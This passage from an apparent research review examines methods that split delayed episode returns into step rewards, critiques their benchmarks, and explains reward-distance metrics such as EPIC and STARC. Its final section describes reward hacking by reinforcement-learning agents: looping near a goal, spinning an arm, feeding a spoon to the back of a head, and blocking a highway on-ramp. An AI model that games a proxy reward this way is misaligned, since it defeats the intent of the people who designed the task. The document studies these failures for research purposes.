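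Spiking agents trained on the recovered rewards in five runs of a million steps on each of four tasks, using TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored steps much as SAC does. Compared with training on the lump sum, their average return in the last ten evaluations was about 13 times as high on Ant, 11 times on Hopper, 8 times on Swimmer and 19 times on Walker2d. Compared with training on the true step reward, it was close on Hopper and Walker2d, clearly lower on Ant and about 2.1 times as high on Swimmer.

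### Which part of the method helps?

To test which feature of a method produced a better learning curve, researchers run *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one feature at a time.

Ren and colleagues trained RRD with K = 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Larger values clearly helped only in HalfCheetah and made a marginal difference in most other tasks. K = 1 is uniform redistribution, which gives every step an equal share of the return, so in those tasks equal shares worked nearly as well as estimating each step's reward.

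This makes RRD's lead over IRCR harder to interpret, because IRCR also gives every step an equal share of the return. If K = 1 is nearly as good as K = 64, most of the lead outside HalfCheetah probably comes from other differences between the two programs. For instance, unlike IRCR, RRD with K = 1 divides the return by the episode's length and uses a network to average over similar steps.

Changing K in the experiment also changed how many returns each update of the reward network used. Every update used 256 steps, which could come from 256 episodes with K = 1 but from only two with K = 128. A larger K also weakens the penalty on uneven rewards, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

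A similar problem affects the finding that RRD usually does better than the version without the penalty. Ren and colleagues conclude that the smoother rewards approximate the true objective better, but they also suggest another explanation, that the penalty reduces noise in training. In the earlier example with K = 64, a sample's estimate of an episode's total proxy reward was typically off by about 60 points. The version without the penalty subtracts the average effect of such errors, but they still affect individual updates. The penalty reduces the errors themselves, because a sample of nearly equal rewards gives a good estimate of their total. Fitting plain least squares to whole episodes, which involves neither a penalty nor sampling, could separate the two explanations, but Ren and colleagues tested K only up to 128.

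Lin and colleagues tested Diaster on InvertedPendulum, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d with 0, 1, 5, 10 and 100 cuts, and with a cut after every step. Performance rose with the number of cuts and then fell. One or five cuts worked best, and neither extreme ever gave acceptable results. With a cut after every step, the loss is that of ordinary least squares.

They attribute its failure to a lack of "long-term representation", since the reward model scores each step in isolation. But the true reward for each step in these tasks depends only on that step, so the model doesn't need to represent anything longer. Their explanation fits the InvertedPendulum result especially poorly. In that task, the robot gets exactly 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole upright. A network that always outputs 1 would fit every return perfectly, and an agent could learn the task from it. If least squares failed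 even there, the likely cause is the training process, not the form of the reward.

Xiao and Jiao, however, had success with a close relative of least squares that fits whole episodes without cuts. It did better than RRD on most tasks, and their tasks included three of the four on which Lin and colleagues saw least squares fail. They didn't run plain least squares for comparison, so estimating uncertainty may or may not have helped. After several years of such experiments, it's still unclear how well least squares, the simplest method in the field, works when implemented carefully.

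The ablations by Yu and colleagues come with numbers, all for Ant:

| Version | Average return in the last evaluations |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,670 ± 403 |
| Without feeding the recovered credit back into the policy network | 1,404 ± 547 |
| Formula without changes in state | 1,106 ± 471 |
| Formula without the effort of the action | 846 ± 673 |
| Formula without the state | 544 ± 390 |
| Without fitting the scores to the return at all | 193 ± 79 |

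With five runs, the difference between the top two rows is less than one standard error, so these data don't show that feeding credit back into the policy helps. The last row differs from the others by much more than the noise. Without the fit, the step rewards still add up to the correct return, but the return is split among the steps using scores unrelated to it. An agent trained on these rewards learns very little, even though they are strictly return-equivalent to the true ones.

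### Points for staying upright

In some of these tasks, an agent can score well just by learning to stay upright. At each step in Hopper and Walker2d, the robot earns 1 point if it hasn't fallen, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. A fall ends the episode. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and falls after 50 steps scores about 100. One that stands still for all 1,000 steps scores 1,000, and one that moves at 2 metre per second throughout scores nearly 3,000.

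A proxy reward of 1 for every step, whatever the robot does, contains no information about the returns. But with γ = 0.99, its discounted sum is about 39 for an episode of 50 steps and about 100 for one of 1,000, so an agent trained on it will learn to stay on its feet. The agent's true return can rise tenfold without any redistribution. So an improvement of this size over the lump sum, like the one Yu and colleagues found on Hopper, is not enough to show that a method has recovered anything about movement.

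In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, every episode has the same length, so a constant reward gives all policies the same value and teaches nothing. These tasks are a cleaner test. Grouping the 13 ARES settings accordingly gives a striking pattern:

| Tasks | Settings | Near the true step reward, with data from a learning agent | Better than the lump sum, with random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for staying upright, episode ends on a fall (CartPole, Hopper, Walker2d, InvertedDoublePendulum) | 7 | 7 | 6 |
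| Fixed length (HalfCheetah, Swimmer) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Other (CliffWalking, LunarLander) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With random data, ARES beat the lump sum in only one of the six settings where staying upright doesn't count, CliffWalking. A misplaced positive constant in the rewards could explain this, because ARES doesn't make its rewards add up to the return, and such a constant would help in the top row but do nothing in the middle one. There are other possible reasons, such as the two episodes for HalfCheetah, and the groups are small.

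The results for the likelihood method weakly suggest the same pattern. Xiao and Jiao single out Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid for marked gains, and all three tasks reward the agent for staying upright. Swimmer doesn't, and they don't name it, although its step rewards are more strongly correlated (0.91) than those of Walker2d or Humanoid. If correlation explained the gains, we would expect them to have named Swimmer too.

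In HalfCheetah, larger values of K helped RRD. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the length of its episodes, which are the longest on average because none end early. It may matter just as much that the agent can't improve its score by avoiding falls. Equal shares already favor staying upright in tasks where the agent can fall, but in HalfCheetah the agent has to learn which movements make it faster.

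The same bonus explains an odd result in Yu and colleagues' Ant table. Two versions, one without the state and one without any fit to the return, reached exactly the same best score, 738 ± 91, after 20,000 steps. The program collects data with only random actions for the first 25,000 steps, so the policy that scored 738 had almost certainly not been trained. Ant also gives 1 point per step for staying upright, so an untrained robot that hardly moves can collect several hundred points.

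So the full method, at 1,670, scored a little over twice as much as an untrained agent. The headline figure for Ant is a 1,169% improvement over the lump sum, which implies that agents trained on the lump sum ended at about 132, much worse than when they started. Almost any method that does no harm would show a large percentage improvement over that baseline.

None of these five studies reports an agent trained on a constant reward, though this would be the easiest control to run. Yu and colleagues come closest, with a version that gives every step an equal share of its episode's return. In Hopper and Walker2d, that return includes a survival bonus, the point for staying upright. Their full method had a higher average than the equal-share version on all four tasks. It also beat a version that shuffled the policy network's internal signals in time before computing the shares, so it matters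 which steps receive the credit. With five runs per task, this is moderately good evidence that the method recovers more than the survival bonus.

### Agents that saw the true step reward

Comparing a proxy reward with the lump sum shows that the proxy is better than a very poor signal, but not how far it falls short of the true step reward. Holmes and Chi include a comparison with the true step reward, as do Yu and colleagues. Ren and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Xiao and Jiao compare their methods only with other ways of handling delayed rewards.

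If a proxy-trained agent nearly matches a competent agent trained on the true step reward in Hopper or Walker2d, it must have learned to move, since standing still would score far lower. Nearly matching this baseline is therefore stronger evidence for ARES and SpikeCredit on these tasks than beating agents trained on the lump sum. On Ant, the baseline reveals a clear gap that readers would miss if they saw only the improvement of more than 1,000% over the lump sum.

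However, agents trained on recovered rewards can outperform agents trained on the true step reward, as the result on Swimmer shows. One possible reason is discounting. If the strokes that get the robot into a good rhythm increase its reward only several hundred steps later, an agent with γ = 0.99 undervalues them. SpikeCredit multiplies every step's share by the return of the whole episode, so progress near the end also raises the rewards at the beginning, which may partly offset the discounting.

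Holmes and Chi's results fit this explanation. SAC, which they ran with γ = 0.99, did poorly on Swimmer even with the true step reward, while PPO, with γ = 0.999, did well. The two algorithms differ in many other respects, so this comparison is only suggestive. In any case, an exact copy of the true step reward would have reproduced the worse score, so SpikeCredit's result on Swimmer isn't a sign of an especially faithful reward.

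### Comparing the studies

Each of the five studies found its own method to be the best overall. RRD beat IRCR, and Diaster and the likelihood method each beat RRD, but the experiments differ too much to combine these results into a single ranking.

| Study | Tasks | Runs per task | Learning algorithm | Includes true step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | MuJoCo suite; 4 Atari games | 30; 5 | SAC; deep Q-network | no |
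| Lin and colleagues | 7 MuJoCo tasks | 5 | SAC | no |
| Xiao and Jiao | 5 MuJoCo tasks, BipedalWalker | not stated | SAC | no |
| Holmes and Chi | 5 MuJoCo tasks, 3 small tasks | 10 per setting | SAC and PPO; Q-learning methods | yes |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 MuJoCo tasks | 5 | TD3 with a spiking policy | yes |

The number of runs determines how small a difference a study can detect. Suppose the final returns of two methods vary equally from run to run. With five runs each, a gap of two standard errors between their averages is about 1.3 standard deviations. With 30 runs each, it is about half a standard deviation. Methods that all work reasonably well commonly differ by less than one standard deviation, so five runs are often too few to show which is better.

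The plots can make this hard to see. Ren and colleagues shade one standard deviation around each curve, whereas Lin and colleagues shade one standard error, which for five runs is less than half as wide. The same results would look much more clearly separated with standard errors. Ren and colleagues also average each point with the nine before it, which smooths out fluctuations over 100,000 steps.

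Settings vary as well. Ren and colleagues store a million steps and train SAC on 256 at a time, while Xiao and Jiao store 100,000 and train on 512. The size of the store matters a lot for a method that keeps refitting its reward. If episodes run to full length, a store of 100,000 steps holds only the last 100 returns. The fit then has less data, but a correction to a movement whose reward was set too high takes effect about ten times as fast. Xiao and Jiao report running RRD with K = 64, but don't say whether they otherwise kept its original settings. Ren and colleagues handled this better by running IRCR with both its original settings and their own.

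Some researchers also adjusted their methods to individual tasks. Yu and colleagues chose two loss weights separately for each task. In HalfCheetah, Holmes and Chi used a SAC learning rate 30 times lower than elsewhere and changed how the program looks up stored rewards because agents did better that way. ARES was still weak there. Tuning by the final score is fair, since a real user would see that score too. But each setting a user tries requires another training run, and a learning curve shows only the steps of the final run.

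Differences between versions of the simulated tasks are probably less important. Ren and colleagues used version 2 of HalfCheetah, and the later studies mostly use version 4 or 5. Holmes and Chi had to run some of the methods they compared with ARES on older versions of the tasks, because the software wasn't compatible. They left InvertedDoublePendulum out of those comparisons because the older version is harder. They report that the only change in the physics of the remaining tasks was more friction under Walker2d's right foot in version 5.

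These differences would matter less if the papers gave final scores in tables, with the spread over runs. Most of the results are shown only as curves, so a reader can see that one line is above another but can't easily combine the findings.

### What a high return says about the reward

Even a perfect experiment of this kind tests the proxy reward only on the policies the agent went through. With RRD, Diaster and the likelihood method, the reward changes throughout training, so a good final return shows that a series of proxy rewards led the agent in the right direction, each while it was in use. The last reward may still be badly wrong about other movements. If it undervalues a better gait, the curve levels off, and without a comparison nobody can tell that a higher return was possible.

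A harder test is to freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. Of these five studies, only Holmes and Chi do this. Their method, ARES, computes all its rewards before the new agent starts training. Its success in ten of 13 settings is evidence that a recovered reward can be useful to an agent other than the one that supplied the data. But those data covered the entire path from beginner to expert, so a new agent that improves in roughly the same way stays close to episodes whose returns ARES has seen.

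Swimmer is the exception. All the MuJoCo data came from SAC agents, and SAC never becomes good at this task. New SAC agents trained on the recovered rewards did well compared with SAC's modest results on the true step reward. PPO can learn to swim much better than anything in those data, but it improved little or not at all with the rewards from ARES. Holmes and Chi suspect that the poor data caused this. If so, the recovered rewards were good enough for a new agent to match the first one, but not for a more capable agent to surpass it.

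## Direct comparison of recovered and true step rewards

Researchers can also compare the proxy reward with the true step reward directly. Few have done so, and the published evidence is mostly scatter plots.

### Proxy reward against forward motion

Ren and colleagues took 1,000 samples spread uniformly over the first million training steps and plotted RRD's proxy reward against the distance the robot moved forward in each sampled step. They report a high correlation, but give no coefficient and don't plot the true step reward. Lin and colleagues made similar plots for Diaster on Hopper, Swimmer, Walker2d and Humanoid, and included the true step reward. Proxy rewards tended to be higher for steps in which the robot moved farther forward, a trend they describe as nearly monotonic. They don't give a coefficient or the number of steps.

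Both methods learned from returns alone that moving forward is rewarded. This is a success, but not a very demanding one, because the state includes the robot's forward speed. A monotonic relation between recovered and true rewards also preserves only the order of single steps, which doesn't guarantee that policies are ranked correctly.

Mixing samples from different stages of training can inflate the correlation. Early in training, the robot barely moves and earns low returns, and later it moves more and earns higher ones. A proxy reward that only distinguishes good episodes from bad ones will therefore correlate with forward motion, even if it doesn't distinguish the steps within an episode. In the X-Y-Z data, giving every step an equal share of its episode's return (1, 1.5 or 2) produces a correlation of 0.82 with the true step rewards. Comparing steps within the same episode would remove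 this effect, but neither paper reports such a comparison.

The plots also leave out any part of the true reward other than forward motion, such as the penalty for effort. In Ant, this penalty is half the sum of the squared motor commands, so running all eight motors at full power subtracts 4 points per step. A proxy reward with no effort penalty could look perfect in a plot against distance.

A constant error can be worse. Suppose the proxy reward in Hopper is 2 points too low on every step. Its correlation with the true reward doesn't change, but a robot that hops at 0.5 metres per second gets −0.5 points per step instead of 1.5, so the agent does best by falling over as soon as possible. This error would be visible in Lin and colleagues' plots, which include the true reward, but not in Ren and colleagues' plots. A method that fits returns should at least avoid an error this large, because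 the error would make its predicted return for a 1,000-step episode 2,000 points too low.

Falls are also rare in a random sample. If episodes last 200 steps on average, 1,000 sampled steps include only about five falls. A sample from the first million steps also can't include movements the agent learns later.

In a maze task, Lin and colleagues mapped a different quantity, the total proxy reward the agent can expect to collect from each position onwards. This total tended to rise towards the goal, most clearly with ten cuts per episode. In the walking tasks, agents performed best with one or five cuts, so the number of cuts that gives the clearest map may not be the best one for training.

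Zhang and colleagues, whose generative return decomposition learns which variables affect the reward, prove that the true step reward is *identifiable* if their causal model and some standard assumptions hold. This means that only one reward function is compatible with the data. The gripper example had no unique answer because the robot always lifted after closing, but their model adds random noise to every state variable, which would break up such fixed pairs. With enough variation, some episodes will differ in only one step, and the difference between their returns shows what that step was worth. The proof doesn't establish how close a network gets with a thousand returns. Zhang and colleagues also present visualisations of the recovered rewards as evidence that they are interpretable, but interpretable rewards can still be inaccurate.

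No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how closely recovered step rewards match the true ones, though one study measured a property of the true rewards.

### How smooth the true rewards are

Xiao and Jiao measured the correlation between consecutive step rewards, known as the *lag-1 autocorrelation*. If it equals ρ, the typical change from one step to the next is √(2(1 − ρ)) standard deviations, shown in the last column below.

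| Task | Autocorrelation | Typical change per step, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| HumanoidStandup | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Hopper | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Swimmer | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Humanoid | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ant | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| Pusher | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| Reacher | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| LunarLander | −0.13 | 1.50 |

In Hopper, a method can therefore reasonably assume that neighbouring steps have similar rewards. That assumption is much less accurate in HalfCheetah, and in Reacher one step's reward is almost no help in predicting the next.

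This doesn't directly show whether RRD's preference for smooth rewards is justified, because RRD penalises the spread of rewards over a whole episode and ignores their order. Rewards that climb steadily from 0 to 10 have an autocorrelation close to 1, yet giving every step a reward of 5 would be wrong by 2.5 points on average. If the rewards instead alternate between 4.9 and 5.1, the autocorrelation is about −1, and giving every step 5 would be wrong by only 0.1. To judge RRD's penalty, we would need the variance of the true rewards within episodes, which Xiao and Jiao don't report.

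The autocorrelations also depend on the policy that produced the data, which is not reported. In Reacher, a robot arm loses points for the distance between its fingertip and a target, and for effort. The distance changes gradually, so on its own it would give a high autocorrelation. A value of 0.01 makes sense if the arm moved at random, because the effort at one step is then unrelated to the effort at the next. A trained arm that moves smoothly would probably have a much higher value, so Reacher may suit smoothness-based methods better than the table suggests.

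### Why a plain correlation can mislead

Even a precise correlation between proxy and true rewards would be hard to interpret. Suppose the robot gripper now runs indefinitely and can pause. When open, it can wait or close. When closed, it can hold or lift, and lifting leaves it open again. Lifting earns 5 points and the other moves earn nothing, so the best policy alternates between closing and lifting and averages 2.5 points per step. The table compares three proxy rewards with the true one. The correlations weight all four moves equally.

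| Reward | Wait | Close | Lift | Hold | Correlation with true reward | True reward per step for an agent that maximises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 105 | −100 | 0 | −0.81 | 2.5 |
| Proxy B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| Proxy C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |

Proxy A matches the true step rewards very poorly but does no harm, because it differs from them only by potential-based shaping. Proxy C seems to match them well, but it gives 3 points per step for holding and only 2.5 for working, so the agent closes the gripper and never lifts anything. If holding makes up just 1% of the sample and the other moves are equally common, proxy C's correlation with the true reward rises to 0.99. The agent still earns no true reward, because it spends all its time holding, which the sample barely covers.

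RUDDER's optimal redistribution, which assigns most of the reward to the first step, has the same problem as proxy A. For the three X-Y-Z episodes, the redistributed rewards add up to the correct total in every episode, but their correlation with the true step rewards is only 0.02.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores harmless differences of this kind. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it takes three steps:

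1. Choose a set of transitions (state, action and next state) on which to compare the two rewards. This is the *coverage distribution*. Also choose how to draw random states and actions for the averages in step 2.
2. Remove any shaping from both rewards by replacing R with

   C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and M is the average of m over random states.
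3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposites.

Step 2 works because shaping changes the averages too. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 increases the reward for entering s′ by γ, but it also lowers m(s′) by 1, so the two changes cancel.

For the gripper, with γ = 1 to keep the numbers simple, the true reward averages 0 in the open state and 2.5 in the closed state, and M = 1.25. The adjusted reward for closing is therefore 0 + 2.5 − 0 − 1.25 = 1.25. Under proxy A, the averages are 52.5 and −50, M is again 1.25, and the adjusted reward for closing is 105 − 50 − 52.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. The adjusted rewards for the other moves also match.

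| Reward | Wait | Close | Lift | Hold | EPIC distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Proxy A | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Proxy B | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.23 |
| Proxy C | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.58 |

EPIC puts the three proxies in a sensible order, which the plain correlation failed to do.

#### What the distance says about regret

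Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the proxy reward perfectly has a regret of at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K expresses how well the data cover the relevant policies: no transition may be more than K times as likely under the best policy for either reward as in the coverage distribution.

The bound is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and roughly ‖R‖, an agent can't lose much more than ‖R‖/(1 − γ) in total, so the bound is useful only if K times the distance is below about 1/16. This requires a distance below 0.06 when K = 1 and below 0.0006 when K = 100. The bound also gives only a maximum for regret, and proxy B has no regret despite a distance of 0.23. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If actions have no effect on what happens,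 all policies may be equally good whatever the reward.

They also tested EPIC on learned rewards in PointMaze, where the agent has to steer around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy and on a mixture of random and expert transitions. The last column gives the true return of new agents trained on each reward, averaged over nine runs.

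| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, mixed data | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from true step rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences between episodes | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state only) | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state and action) | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
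| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the measure misleading. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random agents rarely get there, so with random data Mirage has a smaller distance than any of the learned rewards. With transitions from an expert, who goes straight to the goal, its distance is only 0.00005. The mixed data reveal the difference because they include agents that get past the wall and then wander off.

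Steps stored from an agent that has settled on one gait resemble the expert data here, and the error in the recovered reward that a new agent would exploit may lie outside them. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of all plausible transitions.

#### Using EPIC for recovered rewards

No published study seems to have applied EPIC, or either of its successors described below, to a reward recovered from episode returns. The calculation takes little compute. In one simple task, Gleave and colleagues approximated all the comparisons between several rewards in 17 seconds. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies EPIC beyond its original use, to rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Those rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, so step 2 only subtracts an average, and EPIC becomes a rescaled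 plain correlation.

EPIC would need some care on the walking tasks because it treats adding a constant to every reward as harmless. This is correct for the endless tasks that Gleave and colleagues assume, but in Hopper, where episodes can end early, such a constant can teach the robot to fall over. One remedy is to model the end of an episode as a state that the robot never leaves and where the reward is always 0, and to include transitions into that state in the data. The constant then affects only the steps before the fall, so it changes the EPIC distance.

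RUDDER's rewards are also hard to compare with the true ones because they depend on the whole episode so far. EPIC compares functions of a state, an action and a next state, so it would show RUDDER's redistribution to be harmless only if the state also included the relevant history.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages combine states with next states drawn independently of them, so a reward network may have to score impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting from one posture to another. Its training data contains nothing like these transitions, so its output could be almost any number and could distort the distance. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses knowledge of how the environment behaves to keep the averages closer to realistic transitions. In the paper's experiments, DARD reliably predicted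 how well policies trained on a reward would perform, as long as the environment didn't change much between evaluation and use.

RRD's reward network takes only a state and an action, so impossible next states don't affect it. But computing EPIC would still require it to score random actions that the agent may hardly ever have tried in the middle of a practised stride.

*STARC* (2023) generalises this approach to a family of distances that remove shaping, scale the result to a standard size, and then measure how far apart the two rewards are. EPIC can be written in this form. After scaling, the adjusted values are (−1, 1, 1, −1) for the true reward and (−1.34, 1.34, 0.45, −0.45) for proxy B. Their root-mean-square difference is 0.46, and half of that is the EPIC distance of 0.23.

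STARC distances are more strongly linked to regret because they take the dynamics of a particular environment into account. They bound the worst-case regret from above and below, relative to the range of possible returns. A large distance therefore guarantees that the proxy reward ranks some pair of policies wrongly, and that choosing the wrong one loses substantial return. Worst-case regret includes mistakes about mediocre policies. Proxy B ranks the best policy first, but it ranks holding forever, at 1 point per step, above lifting once every ten steps, at 0.5. Under the true reward, holding earns nothing. An agent that already alternates between closing and lifting never faces this choice, but one that is still learning might get stuck holding.

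### The retraining test

The most direct test is to train a new agent on the frozen reward, as Holmes and Chi did, and measure its true return. A second agent should train the same way on the true step reward. Otherwise, a poor result might come from the learning algorithm rather than the frozen reward.

The PointMaze results show why this test is worth running. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that learned rewards from demonstrations, trains a policy at the same time as the reward. Those policies reached true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as agents trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on the finished rewards got only −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original policies made, but not for those an untrained policy makes.

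The same failure could affect RRD, Diaster and the likelihood method. No retraining results seem to exist for any of the three. Among methods that learn from returns, the main evidence still comes from Holmes and Chi. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls for more tests of this kind.

Results from a related field are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct flawed proxy rewards, then trains new policies on the repaired rewards. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new policies were near-optimal. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran substantially longer than it had during the repair, a problem that a single retraining run of the usual length would have missed. The paper sensibly recommends training a new policy for the same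 number of steps as in the repair, but this means the repaired reward is safe only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

The test is more complicated for rewards that depend on the policy. Diaster's frozen reward may be right for the old agent but wrong for a beginner that reaches the same states by other routes. A strict test of RUDDER would leave out the final correction, because that correction requires the new agent's actual return.

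A reward can also pass the test and still be wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar problem in a reward network trained on an expert's true step rewards in a small grid, where the agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block. The pixels that influenced the network's output suggested that it had learned a different rule that happened to fit the expert's data. In a modified grid, its output was close to 0 when the agent reached a goal. It would also have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroys goals, although doing so earns nothing. This network was trained on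 the correct reward for every step, whereas a network that learns from returns gets only the totals.

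## Observed cases of exploited and distorted rewards

Errors like these do harm once an agent acts on them. Researchers usually call the result *reward hacking*. Most documented cases involve rewards that people wrote by hand or that a program learned from human judgements, but one case comes from research on delayed scores.

### An endless loop next to the goal

In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a small grid along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. Holmes and Chi added a bonus of 100 points for the final step, which makes the best possible score 88.

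They found that this bonus makes the step rewards harder to recover. Without it, every return is negative. If a method then makes all its step rewards negative, the agent does best to finish quickly, even if the individual numbers are wrong. With the bonus, good episodes have positive returns, and a method may assign a positive reward to a state other than the last. The agent then enters that state repeatedly and never finishes. Holmes and Chi report that LSTM-based shaping methods had this problem in their experiments and call it difficult to overcome, but they give no counts.

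The only safe way to reach the goal is from the cell above it. The true reward is −1 for entering that cell and 100 for the last step. Suppose a method gives 30 and 69 instead, and gets everything else right.

1. A stored episode that enters the cell once has the correct total, because 30 + 69 = −1 + 100.
2. An agent trained on these rewards reaches the cell and can collect 69 by finishing.
3. It can also step away for −1 and come back for 30, which gains 29 points every two steps.
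4. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Holmes and Chi used, repeating this forever is worth about 1,440 points, so the agent never takes the last step.

The true return falls by 2 points each time the agent goes round. Even a small misplaced reward can keep the agent from finishing. A reward of 3 for entering the cell is enough when the last step earns 96.

If the agent enters the cell exactly once in every stored episode, the mistake can't be detected from the returns. The same ambiguity arose with the gripper that always lifts after closing, but here the agent can repeat the first half of the sequence without the second. Episodes in which the agent wanders in and out of the cell would show that entering it isn't worth 30 points. Random episodes contain some of this wandering, although Holmes and Chi replaced any whose return was −2,000 or less because they could be unreasonably long.

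An LSTM-based method can have this problem because an LSTM's forecast depends on the whole episode so far, so it can rise each time the agent enters the cell without falling as much in between. If the forecast depended only on the agent's cell, a reward equal to the change in forecast would make the agent lose on leaving what it gained on entering. RUDDER's final correction would cancel the surplus, but an endless loop has no final step. With a time limit of 1,000 steps, the correction would be about −15,000 points, but discounting would reduce it to less than 1 point when valued from the start of the episode.

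### Loops in robot control

Returning to an earlier state is a normal part of a robot's movement. The walking tasks leave the robot's position along the track out of the state by default, so even in a good gait, every stride brings the robot back to nearly the same state. This repetition is a problem only if the proxy reward is too high for a cycle that doesn't move the robot forward.

Suppose HalfCheetah rocks back and forth, moving forward at 1 metre per second half the time and backward at the same speed the other half. The true reward for this motion averages 0. If the reward network has seen little backward motion and outputs 0 for it instead of −1, rocking gets an average predicted reward of 0.5 per step, which is more than running steadily at 0.4 metres per second. An agent that can already run at 1 metre per second would get more reward by running, but a slower one might get stuck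 rocking. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the program can then correct the error because the true return is near 0 instead of the predicted 500.

In Hopper and Walker2d, a loop that avoids falling prolongs the episode. The true reward also includes credit for staying upright, so the agent can still score fairly well. The closest parallel to cliff-walking would be a task that ends on success, such as putting an object in a box, where the agent could delay finishing to keep collecting proxy reward. None of the standard walking tasks ends on success, so they are poorly suited to testing for this failure.

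### Rewards learned from comparisons

The best controlled evidence on exploited rewards comes from methods that learn from *preferences*, which are judgements about which of two episodes is better. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks. In the first, Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In the second, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

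Tien and colleagues produced episodes of varying quality by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions, then used the true reward to generate 52,326 preferences. They trained a reward network on these preferences and trained new agents on its output for a million iterations with three random seeds. They then compared these agents with agents trained on the true reward. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for agents trained on the learned reward and the second is for agents trained on the true reward.

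| Task | Preferences predicted correctly (new pairs) | Return under the learned reward | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward predicted the preferences well in all three tasks, yet the agents trained on it did badly. The third column rules out a failure of the learning algorithm, because the agents' bad policies scored higher on the learned reward than good behaviour did. The same check would work for rewards recovered from returns, at least in a benchmark where a good policy is available for comparison.

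The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun fast. The reward network correctly rated a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target, but it also rewarded high joint speeds, and the spinning produced a very wide range of speeds. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most of the data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network had learned to reward a low *signed* distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

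These rewards came from preferences, but the method is a close relative of return decomposition. It assumes that people prefer episode B to episode A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(S_A − S_B))

where S_A and S_B are the sums of the predicted step rewards. So here too, a network scores individual steps but learns only from their totals. Exact returns contain more information than preferences, but they wouldn't fix the spoon problem. If the true reward is −|d| for a spoon at distance d in front of the mouth, a reward of −d gives exactly the same returns as long as d is never negative. At d = −10, the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10.

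### Rewards written by hand

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine hand-built, flawed proxies in four environments by training agents on them and evaluating the agents with the true reward. It distinguishes three kinds of flaw. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, and one with a *scope* error measures the right thing over only part of the domain.

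*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes an environment in which the agent controls a group of autonomous cars on a highway. The true aim is to keep traffic flowing, and the proxy is the average speed. The agent learns to block the on-ramp so that other vehicles can't merge. This raises the average speed, which is then no longer a sensible measure of traffic flow.

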